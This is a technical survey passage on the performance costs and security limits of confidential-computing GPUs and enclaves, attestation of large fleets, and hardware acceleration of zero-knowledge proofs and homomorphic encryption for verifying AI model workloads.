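*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that alternated between three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher in ordinary mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31 to 41 percent. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the server finished about 50 percent of requests in time in confidential mode and about 70 percent in ordinary mode.

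Better loading software can shorten the delay. In confidential mode, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model onto a B300. Using eight threads in the same loader cut this to 57 seconds, and Yin and Wang reduced it to 8.4 seconds by preparing eight secure channels in advance and copying through them in parallel. Confidential mode can't account for the whole 287 seconds, because one channel could carry the 63 GB of weights in about 6 seconds.

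Servers also move key-value caches between the CPU and GPU when GPU memory runs short. With a 3-billion-parameter model, restoring a cache raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Processing one step at a time cut this to 413 milliseconds, because the cache transfer no longer competed with other transfers.

### Training and the 41-fold slowdown

Training sends far more data between GPUs than inference does. Khan and colleagues timed three training setups on all eight B200s:

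| Model | Number format | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, dense | 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, dense | 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | Not stated | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Their headline figure of 10 to 13 percent leaves out the 8-bit run. They attribute all the extra time to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which they say matters more in 8-bit training because the steps are shorter. But the 8-bit steps weren't shorter, even in ordinary mode, and confidential mode added 3.5 seconds to them instead of 1.85. Something else must have contributed, perhaps additional small exchanges between the GPUs.

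*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger slowdowns. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on four GPUs took 41.6 times as long with encryption.

They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then add up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, this takes n − 1 rounds to add the pieces and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. Each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives, and do the same for the tags that detect tampering. Lee and colleagues count four cryptographic operations for each GPU beyond the first, so k separate exchanges need

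4 × k × (n − 1) operations

GPT-2 XL used 142 exchanges per training step, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. A small image-recognition model with five exchanges needed only 60 operations. Training software splits the gradients into many exchanges so that the GPUs can send some while they calculate others. This hides the delay in ordinary mode, but the encryption took far too long to hide. Each GPU also processed only one example at a time, so it had little other work to do during the encryption.

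Combining the gradients into larger exchanges cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Each transfer took 1.6 times as long to encrypt, but the total encryption time fell by 90 percent, and the slowdown on four GPUs dropped from 41.6 times to about 3 times. With the default settings, the slowdown on eight GPUs was 81.8 times.

Lee and colleagues measured these slowdowns on GPUs that weren't running in a confidential server. NVIDIA hadn't released the software for encrypted multi-GPU training, so they wrote their own encryption programs. They checked the programs against a real confidential H100, but only with one GPU, so the check didn't cover encrypted traffic between GPUs. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for that traffic, which makes the 10 to 24 percent measured on B200s a much better guide to current hardware. Lee and colleagues' explanation of why many small exchanges add overhead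 still applies.

### How the overhead changes with size, batch and number of GPUs

Once the weights are loaded, these measurements suggest a rough formula for one step of inference or training:

overhead factor ≈ 1 + (c × d + x × g) / t

Here t is the time the step takes in ordinary mode, c is the number of commands and small copies that hold up the GPU, and d is the extra delay for each. The variable g is the time GPUs spend waiting for each other's data in ordinary mode, and x is the fraction by which encryption lengthens that wait.

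A larger model usually takes longer per step, but it also has more layers and so needs more commands. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported that the speed loss on an H100 fell from 6.9 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model to 4.6 percent for 14 billion and about zero for 70 billion. The reported speeds imply that confidential mode added 0.55 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion model and 0.69 for the 14-billion model. These models have 32 and 40 layers, so the added time was about 17 microseconds per layer in both.

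At that rate, the 80 layers of the largest model would add 1.4 milliseconds per token. The test didn't show this because the model ran extremely slowly, at about 400 milliseconds per token. An H100 can read the model's 4-bit weights in about 9 milliseconds. If a well-tuned server took 18 milliseconds per token, confidential mode would increase that time by about 8 percent, roughly the same overhead as for the smallest model despite the difference in size.

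Mixture-of-experts models tend to lose more throughput than dense models in confidential mode because they do less arithmetic per layer. On a B300 with default settings, two mixture-of-experts models lost 25 and 28 percent of their throughput, while dense models from the same families lost 13 and 14 percent. On an H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 21.1 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 17.7 percent for the dense Mistral-7B.

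Faster GPUs have the same effect because they shorten t but not the delays. On the same workload, Yin and Wang found a loss of about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell card and 26 percent on a B300.

A bigger batch makes each step longer while the number of commands stays about the same. An extra 2.3 milliseconds is half of a 4.5-millisecond step but only 15 percent of a 15-millisecond one. However, GPUs also exchange more data when the batch is bigger, so g grows along with t. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was about zero with up to eight requests and leveled off at 5.4 percent with 64 or more.

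The effect of adding GPUs depends on how they divide the model. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs must combine their results in every layer. Encryption cut the bandwidth of large transfers by 11 to 18 percent, so x is between about 0.12 and 0.22 for those transfers. Very small messages took four times as long. The delay per command rose from 12 to 31 microseconds in an eight-GPU setup. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 halved the loss and kept 94 percent of the throughput.

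A provider can avoid much of this traffic by giving each GPU whole experts and its own share of the requests. Khan and colleagues divided Qwen 3.5 397B this way, and its loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. When they split MiniMax-M2.7's attention across pairs of GPUs, its loss rose from 9.0 to 14.5 percent over the same range.

In data-parallel training with n GPUs, each GPU sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients. That is 1.5 times for four GPUs, 1.75 for eight and never more than 2. If encryption overhead depends on the amount of data, as it mostly does for large transfers on Blackwell, adding GPUs raises it only slightly. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the overhead depended mainly on the number of operations, so doubling the GPUs from four to eight nearly doubled the slowdown.

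### Links within a server, a rack and a data center

GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, a confidential virtual machine can use all eight GPUs, but NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. NVIDIA left out the encryption to improve performance and includes the NVLink switches in the attestation instead.

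Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, but the software arrived later than the hardware. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user at first couldn't get NVLink to appear in an eight-GPU confidential machine, then later confirmed that it worked with a newer driver.

Several customers can also share one B300 server, each with one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two separate two-GPU machines side by side and measured 510 GB per second between the GPUs in such a machine. But the customer can't fully check this connection, because the server's owner runs the program that sets up the NVLink switches, and the attestation doesn't cover that program or the routes it sets.

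NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale secure enclave. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a single protected area covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them, and runs at close to unencrypted speed. None of the tests described here used this system. Supermicro also advertises confidential computing for racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs in *Secure AI*. If NVIDIA is right that Rubin is the first, the enclaves in those Blackwell racks must cover less than the whole rack.

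GPUs in large clusters normally send data bound for other servers straight to the network card. Khan and colleagues report that confidential mode blocks this. The data has to pass through the CPU's memory at both ends, using the same slow bounce buffers as other transfers, and the virtual machine has to encrypt the network traffic itself. One GPU's ordinary secure channel carries about 10 GB per second, a fifth of the capacity of a 400-gigabit link. Several channels in parallel would narrow the gap. None of these studies measured the effect on a job that spans servers.

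A newer standard would let the GPU and the network card read the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Blackwell supports it when used with compatible processors and software. But Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's 590 driver still uses bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained only initial support for the standard in February 2026.

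No one seems to have published a test of a trillion-parameter model in an enclave. The largest model in these studies is Qwen 3.5 397B, which has two-fifths as many parameters. Existing hardware would be enough for a test, though. Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 TB of usable memory, so the 1 TB of weights in the trillion-parameter example would fit in one server with every link encrypted.

A frontier training run is much further from anything tested. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 2,000 times as many GPUs as Khan and colleagues used in their training test. Most of Meta's GPUs had to exchange gradients between servers, where confidential mode is slowest and no one has published measurements of the overhead.

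## What large enclaves leave unprotected

Enclaves big enough for a language model run as fast as they do partly because their designers removed a check for changes to the data read from memory. Intel's first enclaves, called Software Guard Extensions (SGX), had this check but could protect only 128 MB.

### How a tree of counters protects memory

Encryption keeps memory contents secret, but it doesn't let the processor check that the data it reads is what it last wrote. Someone with access to the memory chips could alter the data or replace it with an older copy. In the worst case, a different program would run while the processor still reported the original program's identity.

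*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes how SGX detected such changes. The processor divides memory into 64-byte blocks and keeps a counter for each block, which changes every time the block is written. It also uses a secret key to calculate a short code, called a tag, from each block's contents, address and counter, and stores the tag.

Suppose the processor has written a block five times. If someone changes the contents, the tag no longer matches. If someone puts back the fourth version with its old tag, the check still fails because the processor now uses the fifth counter value. The counters are in ordinary memory too, so the processor has to protect them. It tags each group of eight counters using a counter one level up, and repeats this until the top counters fit into 4 KB of on-chip storage that nobody outside can change. An outdated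 block would then have to pass a check against an up-to-date counter at some level, and a guessed tag has a 1 in 2^56 chance of passing. After one failed check, the memory controller stops and the machine has to restart with new keys.

The tree takes up space and slows reads. Programs could use only 96 MB of the 128 MB, because tags, counters and gaps between them filled the rest. A fully checked read fetched six blocks from memory instead of one. A cache of recent counters usually reduced the number of fetches, and Gueron measured slowdowns of 2.2 to 14 percent on one test program, averaging 5.5 percent. Programs that needed more than 128 MB had to keep swapping data in and out, and *Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) cites a fivefold slowdown for some of them.

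Each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. Protecting the 1 TB of weights in the trillion-parameter example would take five more levels, so a fully checked read would fetch 11 blocks. In Gueron's layout, the tags and counters would fill about 270 GB.

### What Intel gave up to cover more memory

Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that this leaves only a small encryption delay on each memory access. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) puts the new limit at 512 GB, about 4,000 times the old one.

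| Threat to memory | Original SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads, changes or replays data | Protected | Protected |
| Someone with physical access reads data | Protected | Partly protected |
| Someone with physical access changes data | Protected | Not protected |
| Someone with physical access replays old data | Protected | Not protected |

Intel kept the protections against software attacks by using a method with less overhead. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and the processor uses one to mark each block that an enclave wrote. If ordinary software overwrites such a block, the processor detects this at the next read and disables SGX.

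Intel then moved from enclaves that protect single programs to protecting whole virtual machines, which AMD's processors can also do. Confidential GPUs rely on these virtual machines. Dong and colleagues note that manufacturers have left replay protection out of their latest products. A virtual machine also contains much more software than a small enclave, so an outsider who relies on its attestation has to trust an operating system, GPU drivers and a serving program. A flaw in any of them could undo the protection.

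GPU memory is less exposed because it shares a sealed package with the processor. Dong and colleagues say that tampering with connections inside the package would damage the device. But the virtual machine that controls the GPU and checks its attestation runs in ordinary server memory.

### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel states that its encryption does not protect against attacks by someone with direct physical access to the memory. Published physical attacks have defeated some attestation guarantees. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says these attacks do not change its position. SC Media reports that AMD also considers such attacks out of scope and that neither company plans a fix.

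NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model. Its GPU enclaves depend on the CPU's protection in any case, as Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*.

An attacker can exploit some gaps in an enclave's protection without opening the server. Programs on the same processor share caches and other parts, which can leak information about what an enclave is doing. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves it to the software inside the enclave to prevent these leaks. The owner can also switch the server off, which matters if an inspector expects regular reports.

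These limits are reasonable for a customer who rents a cloud server. The cloud company has many customers and a reputation to protect, and it would gain little from a difficult physical attack on one of them. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry and vetted technicians among the ways to secure a data center, and both the customer and the cloud company want those measures to work.

A company under inspection owns the building, decides who may enter, employs the technicians and can spend as long as it likes trying to forge a server's attestation. If it succeeded, it could report a permitted job while running a forbidden one, which might be worth far more to it than any cloud customer's data.

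An inspector also needs the enclave to stop the server's owner from changing the program or the report, and server SGX gave up that protection against anyone with physical access to the machine. Keeping data secret from the owner, which is what cloud customers mainly want, matters less in an inspection because the company already has its own weights.

### Trusting the vendor's keys and code

Attestation depends on keys that the vendor controls. Intel builds a secret key into each processor, keeps a copy, and uses that copy to issue the certificate that outsiders check. A server with several processors also needs a shared set of keys, so that a program can move from one processor to another. The processors generate these keys when the owner sets up the server and send a copy of one of them to a registration service, which issues the certificates.

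Johnson and colleagues explain that a server can have only one registration service at a time, because the service obtains this key. Two rival states therefore couldn't each run a service for the same server. To switch services, the owner would have to delete the keys and set up the server again.

Outsiders can't read all the code they have to trust. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only one component of NVIDIA's system, the driver's kernel module, was open source, and had to infer how some of the others work. Google reviewed version 1.5 of TDX, Intel's technology for protected virtual machines, but could not review one component because its source code was unavailable.

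An auditor could run the same check on enclaves from several vendors, so that a false result would require a failure in all of them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests this but notes that every enclave receives the secret model and test questions, so one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Each extra vendor also requires another complete run.

### Checking thousands of devices

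Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 GPUs. At eight GPUs and two CPUs per server, an inspector would have to check about 20,500 devices in 2,048 servers. An H100's report contains 64 records, so the GPUs alone would produce more than a million values to compare.

Producing the reports takes little computing. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.7 to 1.6 seconds for one protected virtual machine and its H100. At one second per GPU, reports for the whole fleet would take four and a half hours if produced one after another, or a few seconds if every server reported at once.

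Keeping the list of acceptable values up to date is more work. A data center rarely updates every machine on the same day. If three versions each of the GPU firmware, driver, CPU firmware and virtual machine image are in use at once, the inspector could see 81 combinations. When someone finds a flaw in one version, the inspector has to decide how long to keep accepting that version. Too short a deadline could interrupt an honest owner's training run, while a long one gives a dishonest owner time to exploit the flaw.

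Repairs also change the fleet, and a replacement processor can't simply take over the old one's keys. Johnson and colleagues require the registration service to approve the replacement before it receives the server's shared keys. The inspector also needs a separate inventory of the hardware, because a GPU with confidential mode turned off sends no report.

Larger enclaves would give an inspector fewer units to check. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected area, so 16,384 GPUs would fit in 228 racks instead of 2,048 servers. The inspector would still have to trust the firmware on about 24,600 GPUs and CPUs.

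Even if every device passes, the inspector must still establish that the devices worked together on the declared job. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its own share of the training data and that a verifier could combine the fingerprints. They don't resolve how to handle corrupted machines or the complexity of checking so many reports.

### From a program's identity to a model's properties

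An ordinary attestation can identify the software and the model on a server, but an auditor can't learn from it whether the model helps with dangerous requests.

Schnabl and colleagues add a test result to the attestation:

1. An enclave starts, and the company and the auditor check its attestation.
2. The company sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and questions. Neither sees the other's material.
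3. The enclave runs the test and signs a report that links the score to fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions. It publishes this report in a public log.
4. A second enclave later serves the model to customers, after checking that its fingerprint matches the one in the report.

Their prototype ran on CPUs because the Amazon enclaves they used don't include GPUs. It processed 1.84 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. They give the added cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for a CPU without an enclave. At their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, the enclave costs 48 times as much.

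GPU enclaves remove most of that overhead. PAL*M runs on an Intel server with a confidential H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues compared its running time with that of the same machine without the extra attestation. A standard multiple-choice test of Llama 3.1 8B took 3 percent longer when the questions were in protected memory, and 13 percent longer when PAL*M read them from disk and fingerprinted them during the test.

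Most of the remaining delay comes from fingerprinting the model, which took about 27 seconds for 15 GB of weights. The delay tripled the time for a single question, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, but added only 13 percent to a session of 50 questions. At the same speed, fingerprinting a 1 TB model would take half an hour. A provider could fingerprint the model just once, when loading it, and splitting the weights into parts would make this faster.

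PAL*M can also attest that a company trained or fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset with particular settings. Attestation made fine-tuning take at most 2.3 percent longer for models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. This requires far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning, but Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, so an owner who could forge an attestation could also forge the training record.

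An attested score can mislead if the enclave tests a compressed version of a model and the company serves the full one. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to 4 bits, and it answered 51.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the 16-bit version. Their enclave can attest that the 4-bit version was made from the 16-bit version, but not that the two behave alike.

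### Seals, inspections and new chips

A tamper-evident enclosure around a server could add some protection from outside the chip, because an inspector who checks the seals can tell whether anyone has opened it. Labor would probably cost more than materials, because technicians have to open servers for repairs and someone has to witness the work or replace the seal afterwards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite on-site inspections under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for this kind of access.

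Random inspections work well against widespread tampering. If an owner had altered 20 of the 2,048 servers, opening 285 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, assuming the inspectors could recognize the change. If each inspection took an hour and computing time cost $2 per GPU-hour, the 285 inspections would cost about $4,600 in lost computing time, plus the inspectors' pay. If the owner had altered only one server, the inspectors would have to open 1,946 for the same chance of finding it.

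Chip makers could also restore the memory checks. Dong and colleagues' design, Toleo, replaces the tree with a separate sealed memory device that holds the counters. In simulations, 168 GB of this trusted memory was enough to protect 28 TB. Encryption and protection against changes slowed programs by 18 percent on average. Replay protection usually added another 1 to 2 percent, though it slowed one database by a further 11 percent. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) proposes another way to prevent replays and reports 10 percent overhead relative to the type of encryption that server SGX uses.

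Those slowdowns are for programs that run on the CPU. A large model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs, so the effect on its speed would probably be smaller. But neither design can protect existing servers, because both need new processor hardware. An outsider would still have to trust the vendor.

Chips designed specifically for verification could address both physical access and the need to trust the vendor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect such chips to take six to ten years, which would mean between 2032 and 2036 if work began in mid-2026. Their estimate covers specifying the chips, designing them, checking the design mathematically, manufacturing and certifying them, and installing them across whole clusters. They don't say how long each stage would take, so it is hard to tell how much time governments could save by funding several stages at once.

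Open hardware, whose design anyone can inspect, would reduce dependence on a single company. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect open hardware to take even longer, because states would first have to agree on the design. Inspectors would then need a way to confirm that the factory had built the published design without additions, for example by taking apart randomly chosen chips.

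## Faster hardware and arithmetic for proofs and encryption

Enclaves would need new chips to resist attacks by their owners. Proofs and encryption already run on ordinary GPUs, but they use only a small part of their capacity. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the A100's peak as 19.5 trillion 32-bit integer operations per second, a sixteenth of its tensor cores' rate for 16-bit matrix products. The gap is growing because chip makers design mainly for AI. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100 at 16-bit matrix work but only 1.7 times as fast with 32-bit integers.

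More integer units would speed up only some steps of a proof. Xia and colleagues profiled seven basic operations on an A100 and found several different limits:

| Operation | What limits its speed |
|---|---|
| Multi-scalar multiplication | Long calculations whose steps have to wait for each other |
| Sumcheck, in its simple forms | Integer instructions |
| Lookup | Threads waiting for each other, and integer instructions |
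| Hashing | Instructions |
| Encoding data for hash-based commitments | Memory bandwidth |
| Multiplying long lists of field elements | Memory bandwidth |
| Number-theoretic transform (NTT) | Scattered memory access |

Researchers disagree about what limits the NTT's speed. *ZKProphet* (Verma, 2025) found that the NTT becomes the slowest step once multi-scalar multiplication is fast, and attributed this to the GPU's 32-bit integer units. But in Xia and colleagues' tests, the NTT used only 9 to 17 percent of the integer capacity. It used 26 to 39 percent of the memory bandwidth, because it combines numbers that are far apart in memory. Another NTT, inside an encoding program on the same card, used about 75 percent of the bandwidth, so a better data layout could make some NTTs two to three times faster without new hardware.

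### Splitting a wide product into small ones

A tensor core can't multiply two 31-bit numbers directly. But a program can split each number into four 8-bit pieces, multiply every piece of one by every piece of the other, and add the 16 products after shifting each to its place value.

The same method works with decimal digits. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using two-digit pieces, a program calculates

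- 34 × 78 = 2,652
- 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840
- 12 × 56 = 672

and adds 2,652 + 2,840 × 100 + 672 × 10,000 to get 7,006,652. If the field is the integers modulo 9,973, the program then divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder, 5,606.

These three sums are also a matrix product. A matrix with rows (78, 0), (56, 78) and (0, 56), multiplied by the column (34, 12), gives 2,652, 2,840 and 672. If many numbers are placed side by side as columns, one matrix product multiplies them all by 5,678, and tensor cores do this kind of work well.

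The GPU's ordinary cores have to take the remainder, because that step isn't a matrix product. A program that adds up many products can take one remainder at the end instead of one for each product. A 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 33,000 products of 8-bit pieces.

The number of 8-bit multiplications needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of their width, from 16 for 31-bit numbers to 1,024 for 254-bit numbers. An A100's tensor cores can do about 312 trillion 8-bit multiplications per second, enough for at most 20 trillion 31-bit products or 0.3 trillion 254-bit products, not counting the work of computing remainders. The 254-bit rate would still be about 15 times the rate zkLLM seems to reach when it calculates its witness.

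Splitting is unnecessary if the model's numbers are small enough. Xia and colleagues point out that ordinary integer matrix units can produce the witness directly, as long as every total stays below the field's modulus. In the trillion-parameter example, with a width of 7,168, a sum of 8-bit products can't exceed 7,168 × 128 × 128, or about 117 million, which fits easily in a 31-bit field. Xia and colleagues say 12-bit numbers closely preserve the output of small language models, but with these the same sum could reach 30 billion and would need a wider field or several shorter sums.

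Splitting also works on other AI chips. Xia and colleagues cite MORPH, which runs proof operations on Google's TPUs. It performs up to 10 times as many NTTs per second as an earlier GPU system and has about the same throughput on multi-scalar multiplication. Developers can also choose a field that suits the chip. *MamaBearZKP* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a 49-bit prime suited to the instructions of modern CPUs and reports proofs up to 21 times faster on one thread than with a common 64-bit prime.

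### TensorZKP on a real GPU

*TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first GPU prover that uses tensor cores. The prover rewrites sumcheck and the encoding step of a hash-based commitment as matrix products. While the tensor cores multiply one batch of numbers, other parts of the GPU fetch more data and take remainders.

Lu and colleagues tested it on a circuit, a calculation written out as individual additions and multiplications called gates. A proof for a circuit with 2^25 (about 34 million) multiplication gates took 215 milliseconds. They report that this is 955 times faster than a CPU and 36.2 times faster than the best GPU programs that use only ordinary cores, which implies about 206 seconds for the CPU and 7.8 seconds for the GPU programs.

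A language model is a much larger computation. One pass of 2,048 tokens through a 7-billion-parameter model takes on the order of 10^13 multiplications. At TensorZKP's rate, a prover that used one gate for each would take about 18 hours. The choice of proof method matters more here than the tensor cores do. zkLLM proved such a pass in 620 seconds on ordinary cores, because its sumcheck handles a whole matrix product without a gate for every multiplication.

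The two approaches could work together. Sable, for example, combines sumcheck with hash-based commitments, so its developer could try moving those steps to tensor cores. TensorZKP's 36.2-fold speedup is not enough to infer the gain, because a language-model prover also spends time on lookups and the witness.

### zkPHIRE, a simulated chip

A custom chip can have multipliers as wide as the numbers in the proof. *zkPHIRE* (Daftardar, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip design with 2,267 such multipliers, for 255-bit and 381-bit numbers. At a billion multiplications per second each, they could do 2.3 trillion per second if all were busy.

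Daftardar and colleagues designed the chip's main circuits for a 22-nanometer manufacturing process, scaled the size and power to 7 nanometers, and simulated the running time, but they have not built the chip. It would measure 294 square millimeters and use 202 watts. On a set of standard circuits, mostly from blockchain applications, they estimate that it would be 1,486 times faster on average than a 32-core CPU of about the same size.

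The zkPHIRE paper also reports a speedup of 11.87 times over zkSpeed+, an improved version of an earlier simulated design. Most of the speedup comes from changing the proof to use complex gates, which zkPHIRE supports. Each one does the work of many simple gates, such as raising a number to the fifth power. The table shows the times for a circuit that combines 25 private blockchain transactions.

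| | 16.8 million simple gates | 0.5 million complex gates |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, 32 threads | 145.5 s | 6.2 s |
| zkSpeed+, simulated | 0.152 s | Not supported |
| zkPHIRE, simulated | 0.162 s | 0.004 s |

With simple gates, zkPHIRE is slightly slower than zkSpeed+. Complex gates make the CPU 24 times faster without new hardware, but they help less when few steps of a calculation fit them. Daftardar and colleagues didn't test a neural network.

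zkPHIRE compared its sumcheck unit with an A100 GPU. For a list of 2^25 entries, the unit took 8.4 milliseconds in simulation and the A100 took 586, about 70 times as long. But the A100 was using only its ordinary cores. TensorZKP has since finished a sumcheck of the same size and degree in 4.04 milliseconds on a real GPU. The comparison is loose, because zkPHIRE's unit is far smaller than a GPU and its numbers are 255 bits wide. Still, a designer who compares a new chip with ordinary GPU code could overestimate the chip's benefit.

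Memory takes up much of zkPHIRE's design. Connections to external memory alone use 20 percent of its area and 31 percent of its power. The largest circuit Daftardar and colleagues considered corresponds to 2^30 simple gates, and a single list of 2^30 full-width numbers takes 34 GB. They write that proofs for machine learning would need better ways to move data onto the chip, and they leave this for future work.

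Other accelerators have similar gaps. Of the twenty designs Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tested on a neural network, and all three tests used convolutional networks, an older type of model used mainly for images. One of the three, BatchZK, produces 9.52 proofs per second for such a network on a GPU. Another, LegoZK, is a simulated chip. Only one of the twenty designs speeds up witness calculation and none focuses on lookups, although both steps take a large share of the time in language-model proofs.

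Proof systems also change faster than companies can make chips. In just a few years, many developers have switched from 256-bit fields to 31-bit ones and from elliptic curves to hashes. A chip full of 255-bit multipliers would be a poor match for Sable. Xia and colleagues therefore favor programmable designs and the AI chips that providers already own.

### Why a hundredfold speedup can become 1.7

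Speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If a step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the speedup for the whole job is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

which is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a proof takes 100 seconds and sumcheck accounts for 40 of them. A chip that runs sumcheck 100 times faster cuts those 40 seconds to 0.4. The other 60 seconds stay the same, so the proof takes 60.4 seconds and is only about 1.7 times faster. Even an infinitely fast sumcheck would leave 60 seconds.

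Farheen and Tsoutsos (2026) encountered this problem in *Chimera* with a GPU program for sumcheck. According to Xia and colleagues' review, sumcheck became 7.96 times faster, but complete proofs became only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. By the formula, sumcheck had taken 24 to 45 percent of the proving time before the speedup. Farheen and Tsoutsos explain that sumcheck is awkward for a GPU because each round needs a random number that depends on the previous round, so the rounds can't run in parallel, and moving data back to the CPU between rounds takes time.

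Commitments show the same effect. Xia and colleagues cite a design for an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure) that made a hash-based commitment up to 264 times faster, but a whole proof only 3.85 times faster.

In zkLLM, computing the witness took 44 percent of the time for a layer with 2,048 tokens. If tensor cores reduced that to almost nothing, the layer would be about 1.8 times faster. If the openings also took no time, it would be 3.3 times faster. To make a proof 100 times faster, engineers have to speed up steps that account for at least 99 percent of its time.

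### Spreading an encrypted model over several GPUs

Encryption needs even larger numbers than proofs do. A ciphertext's coefficients can have more than 1,700 bits, so programs store each one as its remainders modulo dozens of smaller primes. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, for example, 17 becomes (2, 2, 3) and 4 becomes (1, 4, 4). Multiplying the remainders in each position, modulo that position's prime, gives (2, 3, 5), which represents 68. Nothing carries from one position to the next, so a GPU can process the primes separately.

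The primes can therefore be divided among several GPUs. But every rotation requires key switching, which combines the remainders for all the primes, so the GPUs must keep exchanging data.

These exchanges are large. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems*, calculate that sending 1,024 tokens from one GPU to another means transferring 1.3 GB of data if the tokens are encrypted and 2 MB if they aren't. When they split an encrypted model between two GPUs by primes, it ran 2.25 times slower than on one.

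A single GPU may not have enough memory, though. An encoded 16-bit weight takes about 110 times as much space as the original. For BERT-Base with 2,048 tokens, Gong and colleagues put the encoded weights at over 700 GB.

AEGIS keeps all the primes for a token's data on the same GPU where possible, and exchanges the remaining data between GPUs while they are calculating. With 2,048 tokens, it reduced traffic between GPUs by up to 81 percent in attention and 58 percent in the feed-forward networks compared with earlier designs. Four GPUs were 3.86 times as fast as one, and each needed 69 percent less memory.

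TurboFHE searches for a good division automatically. It measures how long each operation and transfer takes on a particular server, then compares many ways to assign the work. You and colleagues timed BERT-Base and Llama-3-8B, the latter with 128 encrypted tokens and two public ones:

| Model and GPU | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, RTX 5090 | 17.8 s | 11.2 s | 8.7 s | 8.1 s |
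| BERT-Base, A100 | 24.6 s | 15.3 s | 10.1 s | 8.8 s |
| BERT-Base, H100 | 15.0 s | 9.4 s | 6.3 s | 4.9 s |
| Llama-3-8B, RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | 52.5 s | 30.6 s | 21.6 s |
| Llama-3-8B, H100 | 94.5 s | 59.9 s | 35.9 s | 25.3 s |

The Llama result of 94.5 seconds is a large improvement on Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted run, which took 370 seconds on one H100. It reduces the slowdown relative to an ordinary run from a factor of about 12,000 to about 3,000. The two systems use different methods for the encrypted calculation, so the gain doesn't come only from dividing the work better.

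You and colleagues also report that TurboFHE, which uses THOR's method for BERT-Base, is 24.5 times faster on one A100 than the 602 seconds published for THOR. Much of that gain comes from better GPU code in general. When they moved THOR's method to Jayashankar and colleagues' software, it took 5.16 seconds per layer, or about 62 seconds for all 12 layers, and TurboFHE is 2.5 times faster than that.

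The best AI chip isn't necessarily the best choice for encrypted models. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, runs encrypted Llama faster than the H100. It has half the H100's memory bandwidth but can do 3.6 times as many 32-bit integer operations per second.

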